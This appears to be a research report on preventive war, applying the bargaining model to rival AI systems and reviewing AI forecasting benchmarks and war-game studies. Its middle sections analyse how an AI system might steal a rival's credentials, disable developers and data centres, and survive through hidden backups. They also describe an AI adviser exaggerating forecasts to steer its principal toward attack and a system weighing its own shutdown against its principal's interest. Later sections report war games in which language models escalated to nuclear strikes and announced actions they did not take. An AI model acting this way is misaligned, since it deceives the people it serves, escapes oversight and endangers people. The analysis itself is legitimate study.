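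In a chapter of *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict*, Dong measures how much power states could expect to shift and how uncertain that expectation was at the time. Large expected shifts are associated with war, but the association weakens as uncertainty increases. Bas and Schub's tests in *Peaceful Uncertainty*, which also analyse power shifts and wars between states, give similar results.

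Of this evidence, Dong's result bears most directly on the effect of forecast accuracy. It suggests that if two declining states both expect a large shift, the one that is more certain of it is more likely to attack. Certainty would make no difference to a state that cared only about the average shift it expected, so the effect may reflect the value of waiting for more information.

This finding may not apply to better forecasting, for two reasons. Dong's measure captures how uncertain a shift looked from the outside, and leaders may have felt more or less certain. Periods of high uncertainty may also differ in other ways. Technology or alliances may be changing, for example, and wars are so rare that the effects of such changes are hard to separate from the effect of uncertainty. Quek counts only 16 international wars in East Asia in the twentieth century.

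### Japan in 1941

Surviving records occasionally show what leaders expected and how they used those expectations. Quek studied the notes of the conferences at which Japan's political and military leaders decided on war with the United States. He chose the case partly because the expected power shift changed suddenly in August 1941, when the United States imposed a total embargo on oil exports to Japan, which depended on foreign oil. The notes cover discussions before and after the embargo.

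An imperial conference on 2 July dealt mainly with the war in China and a possible war with the Soviet Union. The leaders accepted that their plans might lead to war with Britain and the United States and agreed to prepare for it, but nobody presented a plan to attack the United States. The foreign minister, Matsuoka Yōsuke, thought such a war was unlikely if Japan was careful. The president of the Privy Council, Hara Yoshimichi, said Japan should avoid it.

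The discussion had changed by the time Japan's leaders met on 3 September. The navy's chief of staff, Nagano Osami, told them that Japan was getting weaker while its enemies were getting stronger. He was confident that Japan had a chance of winning a war at that time but feared that the chance would disappear. At an imperial conference three days later, the first three speakers all made versions of this argument. Suzuki Teiichi, the head of the planning board, estimated that liquid fuel would run out by June or July of the following year even under strict wartime controls. According to briefing papers for the meeting, the American navy would surpass Japan's after the autumn of 1942.

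The leaders also considered whether concessions could secure a lasting peace. According to the briefing papers, they could not, because a stronger United States was "sure to demand more and more concessions". The declining actor in Fearon's model reasons the same way. Japan's leaders also had reason to understand why a state might break an agreement, because in July they had discussed attacking the Soviet Union despite a neutrality pact. Hara had argued that nobody would regard this as treachery.

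The September conference set a late October deadline for completing war preparations. A November conference moved the attack to early December. Tōjō Hideki, by then prime minister, warned, "Two years from now we will have no petroleum for military use." Others expected the gap in aircraft to widen rapidly. The army also wanted to finish its operations in the south during the winter, before a war with the Soviet Union became practical in the spring.

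The deadline made a settlement harder to reach. In November, the foreign minister, Tōgō Shigenori, complained that little time was left for diplomacy and that the prospects of an agreement were dim. This suggests that a rapid power shift could also cause war by leaving rivals too little time to find a deal that both would accept.

Quek tested this idea in another round of his experiment. The balance of power shifted after either 30 or 60 seconds, and the players could avoid the shift by reaching a deal before then. In theory, they should have kept the peace in both versions. War occurred in 88 percent of games with the shorter limit and 56 percent with the longer one. But there were only 35 games, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when Quek replaced one group's first attempts with its later ones. He treats the result as preliminary.

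The records are good evidence that an expected loss of power influenced Japan's decision, but weaker evidence that it was enough to cause the war. Besides changing the future balance of power, the embargo made the existing peace less valuable to Japan and may have angered its leaders. An army representative took the notes and might have given military arguments more prominence. Quek's wider study of East Asian wars also finds that officials can suffer politically for opposing powerful colleagues, a pressure that conference notes may not reveal.

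The case also differs from one in which power shifts whatever the rivals do. Part of this shift was open to negotiation, because the United States could have lifted its embargo. American rearmament was also outside Japan's control, but it had been under way for some time without leading Japan to plan for war. The embargo gave the decline an approximate date, which Japan's leaders could calculate from their remaining oil.

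Japan's accurate forecast of its decline did not make attacking a good decision. Its leaders expected a long war and knew that the United States could expand its forces more. They hoped to compensate by quickly seizing territory and raw materials. To choose well, they needed to predict the result of such a war as well as the consequences of staying at peace. A declining actor that forecasts the power shift correctly but overestimates its chance of winning may attack when, in the model, it should not.

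### Declining powers that kept the peace

Quek chose a case that ended in war, so it cannot show how often declining states choose not to fight. Abbink and colleagues summarise Allison's study of rising powers that challenged ruling ones, which found war in 12 of 16 cases. But a list of such challenges is likely to include the most dangerous rivalries and omit declines that passed peacefully.

*Graceful Decline?* (MacDonald and Parent, 2011) starts from decline instead, identifying 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power lost its place in the economic ranking. It concludes that the declining power retrenched in between 11 and 15 of them, meaning that it reduced its foreign commitments, for example by relying more on allies, settling disputes or withdrawing forces. Larger declines generally led to more retrenchment, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a large loss of relative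 power usually provokes an attack.

These cases do not contradict the bargaining model, though. A fall in the economic ranking may not change the odds in a war enough to cross the strike threshold. A country can also fall behind one rival and still be safe from attack or have others to help it. The cases show that decline ends peacefully far more often than a list of famous wars would suggest, and that a forecast of decline gives a state reasons to conserve its strength as well as to fight.

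Leaders may also reject preventive war because they distrust the forecast or dislike the gamble. Otto von Bismarck argued that no government that considered war inevitable would let its enemy choose when to start it. Over time he became more cautious and came to believe that "preventive war is like suicide for fear of death" (Levy, quoted in Tingley).

Britain and France did not attack Germany in the 1930s while it was still rearming. Ripsman and Levy suggest that political leaders, especially in democracies, tend to have short time horizons, which gives them less reason to use force against future threats. Students in Tingley's experiment likewise fought less when they expected the game to end soon. But Ripsman and Levy add that leaders' time horizons are extremely hard to measure, so this explanation is difficult to test against others.

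If British leaders cared little about what would happen in five years, a more accurate forecast of German power would have made little difference. Levy's alternative explanation is that they waited because they expected Germany's advantage to be temporary. In that case, a forecast that Britain would not catch up in time would have strengthened the case for attacking early.

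## Which features of AI systems raise or lower the incentive to strike

The evidence so far comes from states and students, and neither group can copy itself or multiply its abilities within a year. Whether two AI systems would fight over a power shift that both foresee depends on the values of the model's quantities for those systems.

### The size and speed of the shift

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model to a conflict between humanity and AI systems that have roughly human-level power and goals of their own. He gives three reasons to expect the AI systems to grow more powerful. Under scaling laws, more data and compute make models predictably more accurate, so developers have a financial reason to keep training larger ones. Larger models also sometimes show emergent abilities, which appear suddenly and are absent in smaller models. And AI systems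 may help improve AI systems, with each improvement speeding up the next. Humanity would then be losing relative power and might attack early, or the AI systems might expect this and attack first.

Two AI systems could both benefit from all of these processes, so growth that looks explosive to a human observer may barely change the balance between them. The incentive to strike depends on how unevenly they grow. Suppose that each system's chance of winning equals its share of their combined compute, that they start level, and that war destroys 0.2 of the stake, which puts the strike threshold at 0.25. If one system quadruples its compute while the other stands still, its chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and this shift of 0.3 is large enough to provoke a strike. If the other doubles its compute in the same period, the shift is only 0.17, which is too small to provoke one.

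Small advantages might matter more than this in a fight between programs. If the odds of winning were the cube of the compute ratio, a two-to-one lead would give odds of eight to one. The same uneven growth would then shift the balance by 0.39.

Sudden jumps in ability also create a reason to strike if the rivals reach them at different times. Suppose one of two evenly matched systems will soon gain an ability that raises its chance of winning to 0.8, and the other will gain the same ability a few months later. The temporary leader would expect its chance to fall back to 0.5, so a patient leader would attack before that happened. Its rival foresees this attack and expects 0.40 of each pie from a war today but only 0.16 from a war after the jump. The rival therefore has a reason to attack at once, even though the long-run balance of power will not change.

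Goldstein also cites Levy's point that a rapid shift leaves a declining state little time to build strength, find allies or reach an accommodation. AI systems could negotiate much faster than diplomats, which might offset the lack of time, but faster talks would not remove the commitment problem.

### What carries over from a conflict with humans

Goldstein expects humans and AI systems to disagree about who would win a war. Some of his reasons disappear when both sides are AI systems. Both would run on similar hardware and act on similar timescales, and neither is likely to assume that an AI system could never be a serious opponent, as he fears humans will. But two AI systems would still have no earlier wars to learn from, and Goldstein notes that nobody knows how to convert scores on standard tests into a chance of victory. A system could therefore forecast its rival's abilities accurately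 and still misjudge the power shift.

He also argues that rivals limit their wars by relying on things they have in common and expect each other to respect, such as borders or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. Humans and AI systems may share few of these. Two AI systems would have more in common, since both depend on data centres, credentials and stored copies. Each could spare the other's backups in return for the same treatment.

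Goldstein suggests building AI systems to many different designs, to make it harder for them to unite against people. This could make conflict between AI systems more likely, because systems that reason in very different ways might find it harder to agree on their chances of winning against each other.

Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because any agreement that lets an AI system improve itself a little also lets power shift a little. In the bargaining model, however, a shift below the strike threshold provokes no attack. A limited right to self-improvement could therefore keep the peace if the declining side could check that its rival had stopped at the limit.

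### Cheap attacks and surviving copies

A digital attack may destroy very little. An attacker that steals a rival's credentials can take over its servers undamaged, whereas bombing a data centre destroys some of what the attacker hoped to gain. As with sabotage between states, attackers are readier to strike when a strike does less damage.

On the other side, software is hard to eliminate. A defeated system may have copies in other data centres or a backup that nobody has found, and its developer may be able to train it again. Powell's model assumes that a victory lasts for ever, but it is easy to relax this. Let *r* be the probability that a victory lasts. Otherwise the loser recovers, and the two sides bargain again over the damaged pie at the odds that hold after the power shift. Patient actors then fight only if

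*rD*(1 − *d*) > *d*.

The strike threshold is therefore *d*/[*r*(1 − *d*)], and it doubles if victories last only half the time.

| Share of the stake that war destroys | Threshold if victory always lasts | If it lasts half the time | If it lasts a fifth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.50 | No strike |

Backups prevent a strike more easily when fighting destroys more of the stake. If an attack destroys only 1 percent of it, a power shift of just over 0.05 is enough to provoke a strike, even when backups undo four in five victories.

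Resilience has been a popular proposal for states too. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI infrastructure more resilient instead of trying to win the AI race or slow it down. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human-level abilities.) In the bargaining model, dispersing copies of a system to unknown places has two drawbacks. Rivals find it harder to judge how strong the system is, and a rival that expects the dispersal has a reason to attack before it happens.

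Human reactions could make AI systems lose much more from fighting than the attack itself destroys. Suppose an attack destroys 5 percent of the stake, and there is a one in five chance that people notice the fight and shut down both systems. The expected loss rises from 5 to 24 percent, and the threshold rises from 0.05 to 0.32. Root (2026) reaches a related result for states in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In his game between states racing for AGI, adding shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment can create conditions for cooperation.

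### The advantage of striking first

Surprise is valuable in a digital attack because a defender that knows about a flaw in its software can fix it. If fighting destroys little, even a slight advantage from surprise can rule out a peaceful settlement. When war destroys 5 percent of the stake and the sides are otherwise equal, a 53 percent chance of winning for whoever attacks first is enough to do this. This incentive to strike doesn't depend on a power shift, so a forecast that neither side will grow would not remove it.

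Better AI systems may not increase this advantage. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft paper on competition between AI systems, cite work suggesting that cyberattack is easier than defence when both sides invest little, but that defence may become relatively easier as they invest more. Suppose a system has ten flaws, and attacker and defender have the same probability of finding each one. The attack succeeds if the attacker finds a flaw that the defender missed. If each side finds a tenth of the flaws on average, the attack succeeds 61 percent of the time. The success rate rises to 94 percent when each finds half, then falls to 61 percent when each finds nine tenths and to about 9 percent when each finds 99 percent.

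If real software behaves like this, moderately capable AI systems would have more reason to strike first than very capable ones. The calculation assumes that the defender can repair flaws as fast as it finds them, and that repairs don't introduce new ones.

### How much the future counts

Patience makes a declining actor more willing to fight, and AI systems could be either very patient or very impatient. A system that does not age might care about outcomes centuries away. But developers often replace their models, so a system that cared only about the time it was running would have little future to protect.

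In the base example, where the rising actor's chance of winning goes from 0.3 to 0.6, the declining actor attacks only if its discount factor is above about 0.917. If the shift is a month away and the declining system discounts the future only because it may be replaced, it does not attack if it expects to run for less than a year. This restraint disappears if the system cares about what happens after it is replaced, for example because its successor will have the same goals.

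A growing stake has the same effect as greater patience. In the base example, the declining actor does not attack when its discount factor is 0.9. If the stake grows by 5 percent per period, the actor weighs later periods as if its discount factor were 0.945, and it attacks. Competition over a rapidly growing AI economy could therefore make even fairly impatient systems willing to fight.

The incentive to strike depends on the systems' goals as well as their patience. If two systems aim for the same outcomes, the declining one loses nothing by letting the other take over. Two copies of one model might share goals in this way, although copies working for competing companies may have conflicting instructions.

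### How strong the pressure looks between states

Burdette and Demelash (2025) give the most direct assessment of preventive war over AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, though they study states rather than AI systems. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and think a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

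Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter, quotes the four variables in this framework. All of them have counterparts in the bargaining model:

- **The expected shift in the balance of power.** This covers the size and speed of the shift and how long it lasts.
- **The effectiveness of preventive strategies.** For AI systems, this includes the chance of disabling a rival and the chance that it stays disabled.
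- **The costs of those strategies.** These include retaliation as well as direct damage.
- **Whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable.** The rival might attack once it is stronger, or simply make excessive demands.

In the framework, the risk of attack is highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that change will be rapid, and that whoever gets AGI first will have a lasting advantage. Clark concludes that much depends on how seriously leaders take such predictions, and that slow adoption of AI would reduce the danger by giving states time to catch up. Accurate forecasts would therefore calm leaders who overestimate the coming shift but alarm those who underestimate it.

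According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI might strengthen the pressure for preventive action, or it might discourage leaders from taking great risks while the size and timing of the danger are unclear.

The prospect of a decisive advantage could raise the incentive to strike. The first state to develop superintelligence might become so strong that even nuclear-armed adversaries could not seriously resist. Wildeford describes this possibility in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, but disputes the strategy that Hendrycks and colleagues base on it. If a state did gain such an advantage, nobody could punish it for breaking its promises. Its rivals would have to rely on its goodwill, so they might prefer a dangerous war while they could still fight one.

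The disagreement seems to depend on whether a later war would be as destructive as one today. The base bargaining model assumes that it would be. Under that assumption, no power shift provokes an attack if war would destroy at least half of the stake, which is plausible between nuclear powers. Suppose war now would destroy 60 percent of the stake and the declining actor would win with probability 0.7, so it expects 0.28 of the stake from fighting (0.7 × 0.4). If a later war would be equally destructive, its rival could gain at most 0.4 by fighting, so the declining actor can keep at least 0.6 in peace. If the rival will soon be able to win with certainty and without destroying anything, the declining actor can't count on keeping any of the stake, so it does better by attacking now.

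A declining actor needs to know whether it will still be able to hurt the winner, which a forecast of relative strength alone would not show. An AI system might keep that ability, even with no chance of winning, if copies of it survived or if it had a reliable way to alert human authorities.

The possibility of a decisive advantage does not always lead to an attack. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* divides the case for mutual sabotage into three claims: that China would expect to lose almost all its power if only the United States had superintelligence, that it would use sabotage to avoid this, and that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Leaders could accept the first claim but reject the second because they thought sabotage would fail or lead to nuclear war. This is one way that a state could have a serious motive for preventive war while the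 probability of war remained low.

### When the leader strikes

Preventive war is usually a response to a rival that is catching up, but an AI system with a large lead might act before any rival is a serious threat. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein study this case in asking whether the future will contain one dominant superintelligence or several, a question they call the polarity problem.

In their simple model, the first sufficiently powerful AI system tries to disable all potential rivals as soon as it can. The second system starts later and prepares a defence. An attack permanently disempowers any rival that has no defence in place, so the result depends on a race between them. The leader succeeds if

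attack time < lag time + defence time.

Suppose the second system starts 15 days after the first and needs 3 days to prepare a defence. It will be ready on day 18, before the first system can finish preparing an attack that takes 30 days. If the lag between the two systems is 60 days and an attack takes only 6 days to prepare, the attack will be ready before the second system starts. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally think that the lag is fairly likely to exceed the attack time, and that defence is fairly likely to take longer to prepare than attack. Either condition alone would let the first system succeed.

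The time that AI systems take to become powerful has no effect in this model as long as it is the same for both. Several systems could survive even if they develop in a week, while a long enough lag could leave only one survivor even if development takes a decade. Faster development could still matter indirectly by changing how quickly systems can attack or defend.

In the polarity model, the leader attacks because any other powerful agent might one day interfere with its plans. This simple model leaves out losses from fighting and the chance to make a deal, so the leader targets even a rival that would always remain weaker. A declining actor's decision to strike, by contrast, depends on how war compares with the peace terms available to it.

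The motives can overlap. Suppose the leader would win with probability 0.95 today but only 0.6 once its rival has a defence. Its chance of winning will fall by 0.35, so it has an ordinary preventive motive even though it will still be the stronger side. This is consistent with Burdette and Demelash's judgement about monopolies, since a state or AI system with a large lead has both something to lose and good odds if it attacks at once.

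A leading AI system might still prefer a deal to a strike if the rival could limit its own growth. It might also hold back if victory wouldn't last, since destroying one new AI system does not stop its developer from training another. To keep its lead, the attacker might have to disable developers or their data centres too, which would take more resources than attacking a single program and be more likely to provoke a human response.

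### Who would decide

All of these calculations treat each side as a single actor that receives the gains of war and suffers the losses. This assumption fits an AI system that acts for itself and controls its own resources. Goldstein argues that such systems would not need a government to fight a war, because a loosely organised group could fight as rebels do in a civil war. But the group would have to agree on when to attack and how to divide what it won.

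An AI system that decides on behalf of a company or state may not count all of the damage from war. Suppose the system acting for the declining side in the base example ignores three quarters of it, perhaps because that damage falls on people its instructions don't mention. The strike threshold then falls from 0.25 to about 0.12. A system that expected to be shut down after a failed attack might make the opposite mistake and let its principal decline when fighting would have left the principal better off.

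An AI adviser can strongly influence a decision to attack even if a human makes it. In case A from the discussion of forecast accuracy, the shift is large with probability 0.3, and the declining actor attacks only if it thinks a large shift is more likely than a small one. Suppose this actor relies on an AI adviser that can predict the shift perfectly but has goals that favor an attack. The adviser reports every large shift truthfully and describes some small ones as large. As long as it does this for fewer than 43 percent of the small shifts, a "large" report is still more likely to be true than false, so the actor does best to attack even if it knows how often the adviser exaggerates. Attacks could rise from 30 percent of cases to almost 60 percent, and nearly half of them would hit slow risers.

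Even if an AI system forecasts accurately, its operator may not receive an accurate forecast. The operator would also need an independent way to check the system's reports, or an adviser with no interest in the decision.

Rivals may also be unable to tell whether an AI system acted for itself or on orders. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants playing senior American officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Correctly identifying the source was a key need. If one company's system attacked another's on its own initiative, the victim might blame the company or its government. A threat to retaliate against the company would deter the system only if it cared what happened to the company, or if the company could control it.

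## How well AI models forecast a rival's growth and how they act on forecasts

The calculations so far took the forecast's accuracy as given. How accurately one AI system could forecast a rival's growth depends partly on how regular AI progress is.

### How regular AI progress is

An AI model's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for a task that the model has about a 50% chance of completing. METR is an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, the highest of the 14 models it re-estimated. Time horizons have grown exponentially, but the estimated growth rate depends heavily on the start date used. The last column of the table below extends each trend one year from 320 minutes.

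| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 93 hours |

Two forecasters could therefore use the same record and disagree by a factor of almost five after one year. The forecast also depends on which tasks are used to test the models. With its older set of tasks, METR had estimated that the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which means growth of about 10 times a year instead of 17. The new tasks raised the estimated time horizon of GPT-5 by 55 percent and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent.

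Present ability is also uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, partly because few tasks are long enough to test such models. Of the 31 tasks that should take a person at least eight hours, METR timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest.

Even people who follow these measurements closely can underestimate AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a member of METR's staff writes that their forecasts for software engineering, made only a month earlier, already seemed much too conservative. At the time of the forecasts, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little less than 20 hours by the end of 2026.

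Compute can be a steadier basis for a forecast. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used six standard tests and about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores that models typically reach with a given amount of training compute. The relationship they fitted to earlier models held up well for later ones on four of the six tests. In mathematics, however, the highest scores attainable with the same compute kept rising.

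An AI system that knew how much compute its rival would use could therefore estimate a fairly reliable upper limit for some of the rival's scores. It would still have to judge how close the rival would come to that limit, and it might underestimate how well the rival would do in mathematics.

### From a public trend to relative power

A system could forecast the public trend perfectly and still not know whether it was declining relative to its rival. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each system's chance of winning equals its share of their combined time horizons. If one system stays three months behind the other on the same trend, their odds of winning don't change.

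A faster trend makes a fixed lead more valuable. If the doubling time falls from 196 to 89 days, the chance of winning for a system with a three-month lead rises from 0.58 to 0.67. That increase is still far below the power shift of 0.25 that triggers a strike in the base example. The shift could exceed this threshold if the systems grow at different rates. Suppose two systems start level and one grows 3.6 times in a year. If its rival grows 6.9 times, power shifts by 0.16 and a patient declining system keeps the peace. If the rival grows 17 times, power shifts by 0.33 and the declining system attacks. Both of the rival's growth rates appear in METR's estimates, so it is impossible to tell from the public record alone whether a rival will cross the threshold.

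A rival may also have a secret model that is better than any it has released. If this model is six months ahead of the public one and abilities double every 89 days, the rival is about four times as capable as it seems. Two systems that look evenly matched would then have chances of winning of about 0.81 and 0.19. If abilities doubled every 196 days instead, the same six-month lead would make the chances only 0.66 and 0.34. Knowing what a rival has not released is therefore more important when progress is rapid.

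More compute can shift the balance of power between AI systems without changing any test score. Tests usually measure how well a model performs a task, but a system with ten times as many processors can run many more copies and search far more software for flaws. It could gain those processors in a day through a new contract.

A single system's abilities don't follow a smooth curve either, because they jump when a new model replaces the old one. METR estimates a time horizon of 121 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 214 minutes for its later model GPT-5. A rival that could predict the average rate of progress but not the release date might expect a small shift in power next month and face a large one.

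METR's tasks test skill in software engineering and research, with no opponent trying to make the model fail. A longer time horizon probably helps in a digital conflict, but it does not measure how well a system hides its access, recovers from an attack or persuades people to help it.

The tests also become less useful as models improve, because two systems that solve nearly every task can still differ greatly in ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) finds that records of how models reached correct answers contain information that their scores do not. The study estimated the abilities of 16 newer models from such records, using earlier models of known ability for comparison. Judging the records in pairs was the most accurate of four methods.

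A system whose power was growing slowly could try to prove it by opening these records to its declining rival. But a fast-growing system could try to look slow by working clumsily, so the rival would need some way to check that the records were typical.

### How good AI models are at forecasting

ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasting, compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

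AI models have improved quickly on this test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the best model at 0.102, down from 0.117 for a model released a year earlier. Superforecasters still led by 0.017. The institute, which runs ForecastBench, expected the gap to close in November 2026, with a margin of error from January 2026 to November 2027.

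By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI models had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the results of several AI systems are no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecaster-level accuracy. The data therefore show no clear difference, which is weaker than showing that the two are equally good.

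Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, which describes results from spring 2026, disputes the claim. It points to questions taken from prediction markets, where superforecasters scored about 0.039 and the best AI system 0.059. Those scores are equivalent to missing every question by about 20 percentage points for the superforecasters and 24 for the AI system. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the comparison.

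In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) raises a more basic problem with the market questions: they give forecasters the current market price, and a forecaster could do very well by copying it. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August, and none had clearly beaten that price after allowing for the number of comparisons. One AI system and the superforecaster median came closest.

Metaculus is a website where people and AI models forecast the same events. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in May 2026, ordinary commercial models were approaching the accuracy of the site's combined public forecast but were still far behind its professional forecasters. The comparison left out systems built specially for forecasting, which may do better.

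*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, expresses doubt that any of the results conclusively show an AI system to be as good as a superforecaster. In one analysis, a model scored 0.0934 on 177 old Metaculus questions and a human crowd scored 0.0952 (lower is better). The researchers applied a statistical adjustment to the model but not to the crowd, and without it the model scored 0.0999. The model may also have found articles published after the answers were known.

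These disputes concern a fairly small gap, and AI models are clearly useful for forecasting public events. A rival's growth is harder to forecast, because no prediction market covers a secret training run and the rival may plant misleading evidence. But one AI system might know things about another that forecasters in a tournament wouldn't have, particularly if the two came from the same developer or were trained with the same methods.

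### Predicting another model's scores

In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) tested whether one model can predict how another will perform. They gave GPT-5 written descriptions of tests, without the tests' names or results, and asked it what GPT-4 or GPT-4o had scored out of 100. Over 2,290 cases, GPT-5 was off by about 15 points on average. Always guessing the average score would have been off by 21 to 23.

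GPT-5 did about as well on results published after its training data ended, so it was probably doing more than remembering published scores. Seven doctoral students who made 140 of these predictions missed by 19.6 points on average, and GPT-5 was more accurate on the same cases.

A forecaster with an error of 15 points can still misjudge which of two rivals is stronger. Suppose that one system will score 70 on a test and the other 60, and that the forecaster's errors for the two are independent and follow a bell curve. The forecaster would identify the stronger system only about 65 percent of the time. In case A from the discussion of forecast accuracy, where most power shifts were small, a forecast had to be right more than 70 percent of the time to justify a strike.

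The errors may not be independent, however. If a forecaster underestimates how hard a test is, it will probably overestimate both systems' scores, so its comparison between them will be less affected. Park and colleagues found something similar when they used GPT-5's predicted scores to rank different parts of the same test for a given model. The rankings were right much more often than chance, even though the predicted scores were often wrong.

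The study did not test whether GPT-5 could rank two models, and GPT-5 predicted scores only for models older than itself. A declining AI system would need to predict the performance of a model that does not yet exist, possibly one built with methods the declining system has never seen.

### Predicting a rival's actions in a crisis

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of how language models behave when they run fictional states. Models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 chose whether to arm, trade, form alliances or take other actions, and several tended to escalate.

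In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next action. It then announced an intended action and chose its actual action, which could differ from the one it announced. Both sides acted at the same time.

The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a score from −95 to 1,000 but did not show the models these numbers. Their predictions compare as follows:

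| Model | Average error in points | Predictions within 50 points | Predictions at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% |

GPT-5.2 tended to expect too little aggression and Gemini too much. Claude had almost no average bias.

The share of predictions within 50 points overstates how accurately the models predicted important choices. All the conventional military and diplomatic actions score between 3 and 100, so a model that predicted a border raid (50) would count as right whether its opponent sent a diplomatic protest or launched an all-out conventional war. Nuclear actions are much further apart on the scale, and a model that failed to foresee one could lose the game in a single turn.

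One such failure came near the end of a 20-turn game between Gemini and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 had often acted less aggressively than it threatened to, and Gemini predicted that it would stay with conventional weapons. GPT-5.2 instead chose several nuclear strikes, which the game's random accidents turned into all-out nuclear war. In another game between the two, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real attack, but it still predicted only a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, which another accident turned into all-out nuclear war.

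A declining actor's past behaviour could be misleading for the same reason. The actor may keep the peace until just before the power shift, as in Krainin's delayed wars. A forecaster that learned only from the peaceful years would be most confident of peace just before the shift, when the danger of war was greatest.

Claude was the most accurate forecaster in Payne's games, and it also threatened strategic nuclear attack in the largest share of its games (64 percent, compared with 36 percent for GPT-5.2 and 29 percent for Gemini). When Claude played itself, it used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and the game ended on the seventh. GPT-5.2's game against itself lasted the full 40 turns without nuclear use. These are single games between three models, so they cannot show that accurate forecasting causes aggression, but they provide no evidence that it prevents aggression.

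### Deadlines

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline in the story, and twelve had one after 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 changed most between the two groups. Against other models, it lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of eight with one. It used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The average level of its actions rose from 78 to 200 on Payne's scale, while Claude's and Gemini's hardly changed.

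Payne points out that the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories from those without, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story. In one, leaders learned that hesitation would mean annihilation. In another, whoever held more territory at the end would win an entire mineral concession, so the side that was behind on the last turn had little to lose by gambling, whatever it expected to happen to the balance of power.

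*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) isolates the effect of a known end date more cleanly. In each period, two copies of a model each choose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. The payoff is highest for attacking a rival that does nothing, lower for mutual peace, lower still for mutual attack, and lowest for being attacked while doing nothing. Every game lasts at most ten periods, but only some of the agents are told this.

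War broke out in 65 percent of 80 games when the agents did not know how long the game would last, and in all 80 games when they did. Claude Sonnet never attacked when the length was unknown but attacked in every game when it was known. The games were the same length in both versions, so accurate information about when they would end made war more likely.

Many agents explained their attacks by reasoning backwards from the last period. They argued that each side would attack then, so there was no reason to cooperate in the period before, and so on back to the start. But the prompt ranked the outcomes without giving them values, so this argument does not necessarily hold.

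If the four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, from best to worst, and payoffs add up over the periods, an agent that attacks a peaceful rival in the ninth period gets 4. It gets 3 + 2 = 5 if both sides wait and then fight in the tenth. Both sides can therefore sensibly keep the peace for nine periods and collect 29 points each, whereas they get 2 each if both attack at the start. Immediate war is also an equilibrium, because neither side wants to be the only one to wait. The models may have been applying a familiar textbook argument to a game with slightly different rules.

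In another version, agents could send public messages, and the frequency of war fell to 42.5 percent. Almost all of the wars in both versions began in the first period, before agents could read each other's messages. With messages, 33 of 80 games began with an attack, compared with 51 of 80 without. Knowing that they would be able to communicate, or simply reading about communication in the prompt, seems to have been enough to make the agents more peaceful.

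### Stated reasons and actual incentives

Payne finds that the models gave preventive reasons for their actions in every game that involved a rising power and a declining one. One Claude player wrote that "as the declining hegemon" it had to avoid looking weak. These statements show that models can recognise the theory of preventive war and use it to explain a decision.

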